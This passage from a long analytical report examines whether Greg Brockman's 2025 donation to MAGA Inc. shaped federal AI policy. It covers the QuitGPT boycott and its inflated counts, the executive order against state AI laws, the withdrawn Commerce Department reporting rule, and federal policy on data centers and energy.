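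In February Leading the Future told the Times that the second $25 million would arrive in the first quarter of 2026. Stan notes that it did not come in the first quarter or the second. The payment was therefore late more than a month before the meeting with Lehane, since the first deadline passed on March 31. Brockman may already have been hearing complaints or hesitating for some other reason, and the May protest may then have led him to decide against paying.

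Other pressures were building too. By September, about 100 Democratic campaign staffers had signed a letter urging their party's leaders to refuse its money, according to Yildirim. Staff pressure was probably an important cause, but the dates don't show that it was the only one.

Leading the Future kept the first $25 million and the support of Andreessen and Horowitz, so losing the pledge hurt it less than the sum suggests. Brockman's decision not to give more also didn't end the campaign against the group. On October 7, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported that the employees' favored super PAC was targeting candidates of both parties in competitive districts.

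### No similar retreat on MAGA Inc.

Brockman does not appear to have said anything comparable about MAGA Inc. The published parts of his Slack message concern only Leading the Future. Gizmodo reported that he defended his political giving in his February interview with Wired.

Brockman told his staff that he would not give more to Leading the Future, but no one has reported him making a similar pledge about MAGA Inc. By Mission Local's count, the Brockmans' giving through June 2026 was still $25 million to each group.

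Staff may have pressed Brockman less about MAGA Inc. than about Leading the Future because Leading the Future campaigned on AI policy, the subject of many employees' work, and attacked sponsors of safety laws they supported. MAGA Inc. backed a president and his party, and people are more used to treating that kind of support as a colleague's private business. Some employees surely disliked the MAGA Inc. donation too, but the published complaints are mostly about Leading the Future.

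Bruce Freed, the president of the Center for Political Accountability, told Fearn that boards should consider the risk to a company's reputation when an executive's personal giving overlaps with its business. He was speaking about the staff dispute over Leading the Future. His argument applies at least as well to the MAGA Inc. donation, because it damaged OpenAI's reputation most among customers.

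### The QuitGPT boycott

Activists and digital organizers formed QuitGPT, a campaign to persuade people to stop using ChatGPT, after the FEC filing showing the donation became public, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. The organizers called the donation "the spark" in an interview with Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information. They thought it should have been a much bigger story, and began by telling friends about it. They said in Psst.org's *Raving Against the Machine* that their first Instagram post received 20 million views.

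Some customers cancelled their subscriptions because of the gift. Alfred Stephen, a freelance software developer, called it "the straw that broke the camel's back", according to the technology site Futurism. When OpenAI asked what it could do to keep his $20-a-month subscription, he wrote, "Don't support the fascist regime."

In February the QuitGPT campaign's website claimed that OpenAI had given Trump 26 times as much as any other major AI company. The claim seems to combine the Brockmans' $25 million with $1 million that Sam Altman gave to Trump's inaugural fund, but neither gift came from OpenAI. If executives' personal donations count, Elon Musk's $5 million to MAGA Inc. should count for his AI company too, which would reduce the ratio to about five.

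The site also wrongly called OpenAI the top spender behind the AI super PAC. Andreessen and Horowitz had given twice as much, even if the Brockmans' gifts are counted as OpenAI's.

### What the 700,000 figure counted

QuitGPT's most quoted number, 700,000, could include people who had not canceled a ChatGPT subscription. In early February the website said the people in its running count had "joined the boycott". By mid-month the organizers had changed this to "taken action" and added a footnote defining that as having "shared on social media or joined on quitgpt.org". Under that definition, someone who reposted an Instagram picture and kept using ChatGPT would count.

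TechRadar reported in February that, according to the organizers, more than 17,000 people had signed pledges on the site saying they had canceled or would cancel. That number comes closer to measuring cancellations than the 700,000 figure does, and is about 2.4% of it, if the two date from roughly the same time. The pledge count includes people who never followed through and leaves out anyone who canceled without telling the campaign.

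Later accounts often left out the footnote. In an appeal reproduced in the forum post *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman wrote that over 700,000 people had joined the boycott. In June, Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) still gave that figure as the number who had pledged to cancel. The label was wrong and the figure was months out of date. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* reported that the site claimed four million that month.

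The count changed as follows, with the Pentagon agreement coming before the 2.5 million figure in FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*:

| Time in 2026 | QuitGPT's count | What it included | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 700,000 | People who shared posts or joined on the site | *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* |
| Soon after | 1.2 million | People who had "joined", with no further definition | A comment on the same post |
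| After the Pentagon agreement | 2.5 million | Cancellations, pledges and shares | FOX 4 |
| Spring | 4.5 million | People who joined through social media and the petition | Psst.org |
| June | 4 million | Website signatures, share counts and app usage data | Tom's Guide |

The count fell between spring and June, though a running total of actions should never fall. The organizers may have rounded differently or changed their method. Either way, the numbers are a rough guide to how much attention the campaign received and a less reliable count of lost customers.

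### The gift and the Pentagon agreement

The campaign's count more than tripled from 700,000 after OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon, which suggests that the gift started the campaign but other causes made it large. The organizers told Psst.org that ChatGPT uninstalls rose by almost 600% right after the deal. Psst.org did not verify this, and the organizers did not give the starting level or say how long the rise lasted. A rise that lasted two days would matter much less than one that lasted for months.

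The MAGA Inc. gift probably did not cause a large wave of uninstalls by itself. Such a wave would probably have come in January or early February, after the donation became public and before the Pentagon deal. The boycott's organizers had every reason to publicize one, but the usage figure they cite comes from later. The gift still helped the boycott indirectly, because it gave the organizers a reason to build a website and an audience before the deal, so people angry about the Pentagon already had a boycott to join.

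Even before the deal, the donation was only one of several reasons people might have signed. In February the website also criticized an OpenAI-powered résumé-screening tool at the immigration agency ICE, the effects of chatbots on mental health, planned advertising in ChatGPT, data centers and OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit mission.

In February the organizers promised to end the boycott once OpenAI's executives committed to stop donating to Trump, Republicans and their technology super PAC. By spring they also wanted OpenAI to refuse to let anyone use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. Brockman's message about Leading the Future went a small way toward meeting the original demand, but it was not a permanent commitment and it left out Trump.

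### How much it cost OpenAI

The organizers estimated that they had directly caused more than 200,000 subscription cancellations. If each subscriber paid $20 a month, OpenAI would lose about $48 million a year, or 0.4% of its roughly $13 billion annual revenue in late 2025. That loss would be larger than the couple's gift to MAGA Inc., but the company could easily absorb it.

The organizers also claimed to have reduced OpenAI's "market cap" by $1.5 billion. OpenAI was a private company with no daily share price, so nobody could have observed such a fall. The organizers probably multiplied the number of lost subscriptions by an estimate of what each was worth to investors.

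ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users around the time of the Pentagon agreement, according to FOX 4. In September 2026, OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly users in all. QuitGPT's highest count, 4.5 million, is less than 0.4% of the 1.2 billion, even if everyone who shared a post had left. The estimated 200,000 cancellations are less than 0.02%.

These comparisons make the boycott look a little weaker than it may have been. Many of the 1.2 billion users pay nothing, so losing a paying subscriber matters more than losing an average user. Losing an institution can matter even more. The organizers said 500 people at the University of Edinburgh had signed a call to cancel a contract worth over a million dollars a year. OpenAI's user numbers also don't show how fast the company would have grown without the boycott. Weekly cancellation figures from January and February 2026 would be the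 best way to measure how much the MAGA Inc. gift itself hurt OpenAI, since they would predate most of the anger about the Pentagon.

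## The federal effort to override state AI laws

People most often link the Brockmans' gift to Trump's executive order against state AI laws. OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state rules in March 2025. The Brockmans gave $25 million to MAGA Inc. on September 12, and Trump signed the order 90 days later, on December 11. But Trump had publicly called for preemption before the couple gave, and the order did not itself cancel any state law.

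### The push for preemption before the gift

OpenAI (2025) made its request in a March 13 letter, signed by Chris Lehane, to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting ideas for an AI Action Plan. OpenAI complained that state legislators had already introduced 781 AI-related bills that year. It proposed that AI companies voluntarily work with the federal government on the risks and capabilities of their models in exchange for protection from state rules on "frontier model security", meaning the safety of the most advanced systems. It gave the example of SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024.

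OpenAI argued that state laws helped China because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. In a footnote, it acknowledged that preemption "will require an act of Congress."

Just Security, a law and policy journal, compared the submissions and found that Google and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, also asked for preemption. Google's request covered state laws "that affect frontier AI models", which is close to OpenAI's wording. Congress had been paying attention to preemption since 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides*.

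In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of Trump's budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1. *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (The Markup, 2025) describes a small Republican rebellion before the vote. The dissenters worried about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights.

The Senate vote against the moratorium makes preemption look more unpopular than it was. Ted Cruz, the Republican senator trying to save the moratorium, had agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican opponent, to shorten it to five years and exempt some state laws. The deal collapsed during the final voting, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Blackburn then joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis voted against the amendment,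 so even Cruz must have voted for it. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out.

Cruz also said that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" in a private conversation the night before, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. Trump made a similar public statement three weeks later, on July 23, when he presented the AI Action Plan and called for "a single federal standard, not 50 different states regulating this industry", according to Spokane Public Radio's *Trump says fewer regulations needed to win the AI race* (2025). Under the plan, federal agencies were to withhold funding from states with burdensome AI rules, according to PBS's *Trump reveals AI action plan shaped by his tech supporters*.

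MAGA Inc. received the Brockmans' money 51 days after that speech.

### What the December order does

In November 2025 Republicans in Congress tried again to preempt state AI laws. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to add the measure to a defense bill that Congress had to pass, and Trump posted his support, writing "We MUST have one Federal Standard", according to Axios' *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* (2025). That attempt failed too. Trump signed Executive Order 14365 about three weeks after his post.

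The text, published as Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has nine sections. The first two give reasons and state the policy, which is a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI. The ninth is standard legal language. The other six give instructions:

| Section | Instruction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The attorney general sets up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 |
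| 4 | The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 |
| 5 | Commerce makes states with listed laws ineligible for leftover federal broadband money, and other agencies consider similar conditions on their grants | March 11, 2026, for the broadband rule |
| 6 | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a national reporting standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list |
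| 7 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when federal consumer law preempts state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs | March 11, 2026 |
| 8 | Two White House advisers write a preemption proposal for Congress | None |

The order singles out only one state law, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which covered AI systems whose decisions disadvantage protected groups. Section 7 offers a legal theory for overriding such laws. Federal law already forbids companies from deceiving consumers. Under this theory, a state that makes a developer change a model's accurate answer to avoid unequal results is requiring deception, so the federal ban should override the state law.

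Colorado's law had little to do with the frontier safety rules OpenAI had written about in March. Sections 4 and 6 are closer to what the company requested. Section 4 directs the Commerce Department to look for state laws that may violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information, and Section 6 could replace state reporting rules with a federal one. California's main AI safety law consists largely of disclosure and reporting requirements.

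Under Section 8, the proposal to Congress must not override certain state laws, including those on child safety and states' own use of AI, and most rules on data center infrastructure.

### What it cannot do without Congress

An executive order is a president's instruction to his own officials, so it cannot override a state law unless the Constitution or an act of Congress already provides that power. The task force has to persuade a judge. The FCC and the FTC can use only the powers that Congress has given them, and under the order, Commerce can withhold broadband money only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

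Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote within days that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers his objections to each later federal step. Butler opposes the policy, but OpenAI, which supported it, had made the same legal point in its footnote nine months earlier. Section 8 of the order would be unnecessary if the president could preempt state laws by himself.

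The order gave OpenAI no exemptions, so the company still had to follow the same state laws after Trump signed it.

### Lawsuits and withheld money

The attorney general created the task force on January 9, 2026, a day before the deadline, in a memo titled *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*. On April 24 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection both by forcing developers to discriminate and by letting them discriminate to promote diversity, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* by Cooper, Weaver and colleagues. The department did not immediately respond when asked whether the task force was behind the case, Axios reported in *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

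On May 14, before any court had ruled, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the state's AI law. The new law is based on giving people notice, and EPIC said it dropped many important safety and testing requirements. This is the closest the federal campaign has come to eliminating a state AI law. The lawsuits probably helped, but they may not have been the only reason, since Colorado's legislature had amended the law before.

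The FTC missed its March deadline. On July 1 it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a draft statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal rules. By then Colorado had repealed the version the draft discussed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). In August the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against a Minnesota ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. A federal judge was then considering whether to block the ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast still treated a court ruling on the administration's preemption theories as something to watch for.

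The broadband money gives the administration a more direct form of pressure. About $20 billion was still on hold in June, when Arielle Roth, the official in charge of it, told a House subcommittee to expect new guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). In September her agency indicated that further guidance was not coming soon, according to Neenan's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026).

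Even an unfinished rule can have some effect, because a state that doesn't know whether an AI law will cost it money may hesitate to pass one. States can also take the money and dispute the terms. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that in November California accepted its broadband funding while insisting on enforcing its net neutrality rules. That dispute was about telecommunications, but California could take the same approach to its AI laws.

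### The bills in Congress

The White House sent Congress its proposal on March 20, 2026. Jones Day's *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026) says the proposal asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens and to have existing regulators, not a new agency, oversee AI. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says Congress was unlikely to pass the proposal as written.

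Members of Congress then wrote narrower or stricter bills of their own. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a different draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

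Obernolte and Trahan's bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce their general laws, protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI. The new frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois cover almost exactly the areas the bill would close to states, so it would help a company like OpenAI far more than a lawsuit over Colorado's discrimination rules would.

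In November, though, Trahan published a summary that called for "floor preemption", in which federal law sets a minimum and states can keep any rule that protects people more. The December order did the reverse by targeting the state laws that placed the heaviest requirements on companies. A floor would also leave OpenAI facing different rules in different states, which was its original complaint. Companies and states would probably fight in court over which state laws count as more protective.

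Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump can veto what they pass. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues that this favors a light federal law, because the administration opposes heavy regulation. Londono writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, which would welcome such a law. Even with their majorities, Democrats would need the votes of 30 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to override a veto if everyone voted. It seems at least as likely that no bill will pass and the state laws will stay in place.

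### The states went ahead

Six months after the order, states were increasingly passing the kind of laws Trump had warned them against, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Three of these laws matter most to OpenAI because they apply to developers of the most advanced models.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets a 72-hour limit for incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million, which is unlikely to matter much to a company with OpenAI's revenue.

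Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Akerman points out that California and New York require safety plans but have no clear way to check whether companies follow them. Illinois adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. The governor signed the law in July 2026, seven months into the federal campaign, and the audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

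StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reported that New York's attorney general set up a unit in November to enforce the state's AI laws. States have also used older laws. On October 14, eight attorneys general filed coordinated suits accusing OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*. The suits concern children's safety online and rely on general bans on unfair and deceptive business practices. The FRONTIER Act would leave both those bans and child safety laws in place, and the December order told White House advisers to leave child safety laws alone, so preemption on these terms would probably not have prevented the lawsuits against OpenAI.

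### OpenAI's change of position

By June 2026 OpenAI was praising the kind of state law it had asked the federal government to override. Transformer reported that when OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315, it suggested that the bill, along with SB 53 and the RAISE Act, could set the standard for federal law. Lehane called this "reverse federalism".

OpenAI may have changed its mind less than this suggests. In its 2025 letter, it objected mainly to a patchwork of state rules, and three large states with similar rules are much less of a patchwork than 781 separate bills. A big company can write one safety framework that satisfies all three. Reverse federalism is also compatible with preemption, since Congress could copy the states' rules into a federal law and forbid states to go further. That would give OpenAI a single national standard, though a stricter one than the voluntary partnership it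 proposed in 2025.

By mid-2026, OpenAI also had less to lose by endorsing SB 315. Congress had twice failed to preempt state laws, employees were complaining about the company's support for a weaker Illinois bill, and SB 53 was already in force. The endorsement is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI or Brockman wanted in September 2025.

OpenAI's position on SB 315 and the RAISE Act differed from that of some of its allies. The American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, opposed both bills. If the administration was carrying out an AI donor's wishes in 2026, its position was closer to Andreessen Horowitz's than to OpenAI's.

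### Whether the timing points to the gift

The dates give some support to the idea that the gift helped. OpenAI had said in writing that it wanted preemption. Its president then gave $25 million to a super PAC that Trump would later call his own, and within three months Trump issued an order without waiting for Congress. The December order also went further than his July plan, which had threatened to withhold funds, by adding a team of government lawyers whose only job was to challenge state AI laws.

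So many people called state laws a "patchwork" that the word's appearance in both the order and OpenAI's letter doesn't show who influenced whom. OpenAI complained of a "patchwork of regulations", and the Business Roundtable used the word about state privacy laws in its own submission.

Trump announced his position in July and the Brockmans gave the money in September, so the gift itself cannot have caused the position. By about July 1, more than ten weeks before the money arrived, the moratorium had passed the House and Trump had reportedly endorsed the compromise on it. A promise of the money could explain his position only if the couple made it by early summer, and there is no evidence that they did.

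Congress's schedule explains the order's December date better than the Brockmans' donation does. Trump backed a moratorium in the summer and a second attempt in November, and both failed. According to the order, the administration must act until a national standard exists, as one would expect from a president who had just failed to get one. He might well have signed the same order that month if the Brockmans had given nothing.

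Plenty of other people were pressing Trump to override state AI laws. Cruz and Scalise led the efforts in Congress. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had a formal role in nearly every instruction in the executive order, and Andreessen had long argued for minimal regulation. The Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025), the official record of the signing, lists Sacks, Cruz and Apple's Tim Cook among the people who were involved or mentioned, but nobody from OpenAI. The equivalent list for the July speech, in the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Signing Executive Orders at the Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2025), includes the heads of Nvidia and AMD but also nobody from OpenAI. These absences are only weak evidence against Brockman's influence, because a donor can influence a decision without attending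 the ceremony.

The Justice Department gave direct legal support to Musk's company xAI, not OpenAI. Musk, who was suing OpenAI and Brockman at the time, had also given to MAGA Inc. If a donation followed by a helpful decision suggests a favor, the case against Musk is at least as strong as the case against Brockman. The inference is weak for both men, since xAI had brought the Colorado suit itself and the administration already disliked that law.

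In *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), Campaign Legal Center blames the industry's money as a whole, arguing that AI companies and executives began spending heavily on Trump in late 2024 and got clear "returns" in policy. This explanation fits the dates better, because the donations to Trump's inauguration came before the Action Plan. It also makes the Brockmans' gift less important, since most of the policy was in place before they gave. But the same companies were also lobbying openly for preemption, and many Republicans disliked regulation anyway, so the timing can't show how much difference the money made.

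The policy may also have attracted the gift, since Brockman could already see in September 2025 that Trump wanted to override state AI laws.

The gift could still have made preemption a higher priority in the fall of 2025 or affected which laws the order covered. Testing this would require successive drafts of the order and records of any contact between the Brockmans and the White House that fall. If a clause protecting frontier developers appeared only after September 12, that would be much stronger evidence of influence than the order coming 90 days after the gift.

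## Other federal decisions that affected OpenAI

OpenAI had a stake in more than a dozen federal decisions in 2025 and 2026, including the executive order on state laws. Several were made before MAGA Inc. received the Brockmans' money on September 12, 2025, and several went against the company. Apart from the executive order, journalists have tied the gift most directly to the withdrawal of a proposed rule on reporting by AI developers.

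### The reporting rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed the rule on September 11, 2024, to carry out an executive order that President Biden had signed the previous October. According to the text in the Federal Register (2024), a company would have had to report to the bureau if it did either of two things:

- trained an AI model using more than 10²⁶ calculations
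- acquired a computing cluster with very fast internal networking that could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ calculations per second

A cluster running at that theoretical speed would perform 10²⁶ calculations in just under 12 days. Building one takes roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In 2024 the bureau thought that all or virtually all models in use fell below the training threshold, but the Stargate data centers would almost certainly have brought OpenAI under the rule.

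Every three months, a company would have emailed the bureau a notice of its large training runs and clusters, including any planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions about training plans, security against theft, and who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The company would also have had to hand over the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous, such as help someone make a biological weapon, find flaws in software or copy itself.

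The Bureau of Industry and Security called the information "vital" for ensuring that these systems were reliable and hard to misuse. It would have kept the answers confidential. The rule would not have let the bureau approve or block a model, and it never took effect, so OpenAI was not relieved of any existing duty.

### Who opposed it

In September 2026, Freddy Brewster of The Lever, an investigative news site, linked the rule's death to the industry's donations and to a "pressure campaign" by AI companies. Raw Story's *'Blockbuster story' links $50 million pro-Trump contributions to death of major safeguard* (2026) summarizes his findings.

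The comments trade groups filed in October 2024 were milder than that phrase suggests. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) supported the bureau's efforts in principle but wanted one or two reports a year instead of four, 60 days to answer questions, and a guarantee that nobody could obtain the reports through public records requests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for annual reports and similar secrecy. Both groups said the bureau had underestimated the work involved.

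The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), part of the political network built by the Koch brothers, called for the rule to be withdrawn. It argued that the bureau was abusing the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law meant to keep the military supplied. The Center for AI Policy backed the rule in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) and urged Congress to authorize it explicitly, which would have answered the legal objection.

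These comments don't rule out a harder campaign later. The groups wrote them before the 2024 election, when asking the Biden administration to drop one of its own AI policies would have achieved little. After Trump won, companies could ask for more, and do so in private. OpenAI's March 2025 proposal for a voluntary partnership suggests that the company preferred to share such information by choice, but it is not evidence that OpenAI lobbied against this rule.

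### When the rule died

Brewster wrote that Commerce "formally withdrew" the rule from its regulatory agenda less than three months after the Brockmans donated, which means by about December 12, 2025. The agenda lists the regulations that each federal agency is working on.

The best evidence for a link is that the rule was still on the list just before the donation. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), published on September 8, listed it among rules at the final stage. MAGA Inc. received the money four days later, and the rule was no longer on the list by mid-December.

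The listing did not mean that Trump's officials wanted to put the reporting rule into effect, though. The same article marked new items with an asterisk, and the rule had none, so it was probably left over from the Biden administration's last agenda. The final-stage list also included the planned repeal of Biden's limits on chip exports, so an entry there could mean that a Biden policy was being undone.

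Trump had already undercut the rule eight months earlier by revoking Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. Three days later he told agencies to review everything they had done under the order. The Defense Production Act still let Commerce demand reports, but a presidential order no longer required it to. By September the rule had little chance of taking effect, with or without the Brockmans' donation.

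The Commerce Department may have withdrawn the rule when it did simply because it was clearing an inactive entry from its regulatory agenda. On September 15, three days after the gift, the White House budget office sent every agency instructions for preparing the next agenda, according to the Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations*. Officials then had to decide which planned rules to keep. The Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations* explains that a withdrawn rule is listed in the next edition as a "completed" action. Commerce's introduction to that edition did not appear in the Federal Register until August 14, 2026, which may be why journalists noticed the withdrawal so late.

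The rule would also have required little staff time from OpenAI. The bureau estimated 5,000 hours of work a year across as many as 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Even at ten times that estimate and $300 an hour, each company would have paid about $1 million a year. Avoiding that expense alone would not explain a $25 million donation. OpenAI might have cared more about keeping its plans and test results private, or about stopping a first step toward stricter rules, but its largest rivals would have gained just as much from the rule's withdrawal.

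The MAGA Inc. gifts that Raw Story itemizes add up to $44 million, less than the $50 million in its headline. They include $9 million from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz in March 2025, but MAGA Inc.'s own report shows $5 million from them that month.

### Federal control over models in 2026

In the year after it dropped the reporting rule, the administration moved toward a more intrusive policy of government review of powerful models, and Trump was due to sign an order on it in May 2026. According to Lawfare's analysis, the policy gave officials access to a model up to 90 days before its release, which would have slowed participating companies. Lawfare also warned that officials could favor some companies through their choice of "trusted partners" for early access.

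Trump didn't sign the AI executive order. TechRound's *Musk Zuckerberg and Sacks Just Reminded Everyone Who Really Runs US Tech* attributes this to last-minute calls from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, and notes that OpenAI had supported the order. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, also credits the industry's lobbying. Musk and Meta denied being the deciding factor, and Trump said he didn't want to endanger the country's lead over China. The decision went against OpenAI's public position eight months after its president's gift, but it may not have hurt the company much, since OpenAI also avoided a possible delay to its products.

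By June the administration was intervening in individual companies instead. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described a mixture of voluntary frameworks and one-off actions with few published standards. In the clearest case, the government blocked access to Mythos, a model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then released it to companies and agencies after deciding that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, according to *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* (Zimmermann, 2026).

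Some executives who had backed Trump were calling the new system worse than anything Biden had proposed, according to a Politico report cited in Constantin's *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026). PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) found parts of the industry nostalgic for Biden-style regulation. They had some reason to be, because Biden's reporting rule applied the same numerical thresholds to every company, while the new system left companies dependent on officials' judgment.

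That kind of discretion makes favoritism easier and much harder to detect. Outsiders can see when the government excuses a donor from a published reporting rule, but they have nothing to compare Lutnick's case-by-case decisions with. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that a watchdog group has sued for records of what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime". In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* reported that the White House had asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety center to report informally to one of its offices. This put the people who test models closer to a president whose super PAC had taken millions from AI executives, but it is not evidence that anyone changed a test result for OpenAI.

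### Data centers and Stargate

OpenAI's largest interest in federal policy was probably construction. Its *Economic Blueprint* of January 2025 proposed special zones where companies could get faster permits for AI infrastructure and the power plants to supply it.

On January 21, 2025, the day after his inauguration, Trump hosted the Stargate announcement and promised to use emergency declarations to get the project built. On July 23 he signed an order to speed up federal permits for large data centers, including any that needed more than 100 megawatts of new power. He directed agencies to shorten environmental reviews and offer federal land. Stargate's sites were many times larger than the 100-megawatt minimum, so OpenAI stood to gain, along with every other builder of large data centers.

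Both decisions came before the gift and may have encouraged it.

Federal decisions after the gift were mixed for OpenAI. On October 23, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told federal energy regulators to consider rules for connecting large power users to the grid more quickly. Four days later, OpenAI asked the White House in a letter to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers. On November 5, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee some of the industry's borrowing. She withdrew the remark within hours, and the next day, eight weeks after the gift, Sacks announced that there would be "no federal bailout for AI." Altman said that OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centers, so the company may not have lost anything it was seriously pursuing.

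In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The permits could have delayed the overseas data centers OpenAI had announced, including one in the United Arab Emirates. This rule was separate from the reporting rule, which the department also withdrew. The administration had drafted the chip rule itself, and an official described the discussions as preliminary.

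Many others besides OpenAI had an interest in more data centers. Public Citizen alleges that Commerce Secretary Lutnick promoted their construction while his former company, Newmark, was arranging more than $25 billion in data center deals. His son Kyle sits on Newmark's board. If the allegation is right, Lutnick had a family reason, unrelated to any donor, to favor construction.

Towns, counties and states issue most of the permits for a data center, and much of the opposition is local, so even a very friendly president can give builders only part of what they need. *Trump's Rabid Refusal to Regulate AI Isn't Even Good for AI* (Aronoff, 2026), an opinion article in The New Republic, argues that the administration's permissiveness has harmed AI companies as well as public health and the environment. That seems plausible for data centers, since people who expect no protection from the federal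 government have more reason to fight a project locally.

### Electricity

In its October 2025 letter to the White House, OpenAI said the United States should build 100 gigawatts of generating capacity a year. It said the country had added 51 gigawatts in 2024, while China had added 429. OpenAI's *Economic Blueprint* had said that solar arrays, wind farms and nuclear reactors needed faster permits.

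Trump supported generating more power, but not from all of those sources. The budget law he signed on July 4, 2025 ended tax credits for wind and solar projects unless they started construction within a year or began operating by the end of 2027. Later that month, the Interior Department required its secretary's office to sign off on wind and solar projects on federal land. The July 23 data center order listed gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment among the things a project might need, but not wind or solar equipment.

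These decisions probably hurt OpenAI somewhat. The US Energy Information Administration expected solar panels and batteries to make up 81% of the capacity added to the grid in 2025, so discouraging them makes power scarcer and more expensive for everyone who buys it. OpenAI could partly avoid the problem because data centers also run on gas, and its first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, has its own gas turbines. The Brockmans donated after these decisions, so they supported Trump despite an energy policy that conflicted with OpenAI's requests.

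Tariffs are another cost for data centers, which use a great deal of copper in their wiring and power equipment. In July 2026 the Commerce Department said it was working on a way to add more products to its copper tariffs, according to MLex (2026).

### The Pentagon agreement

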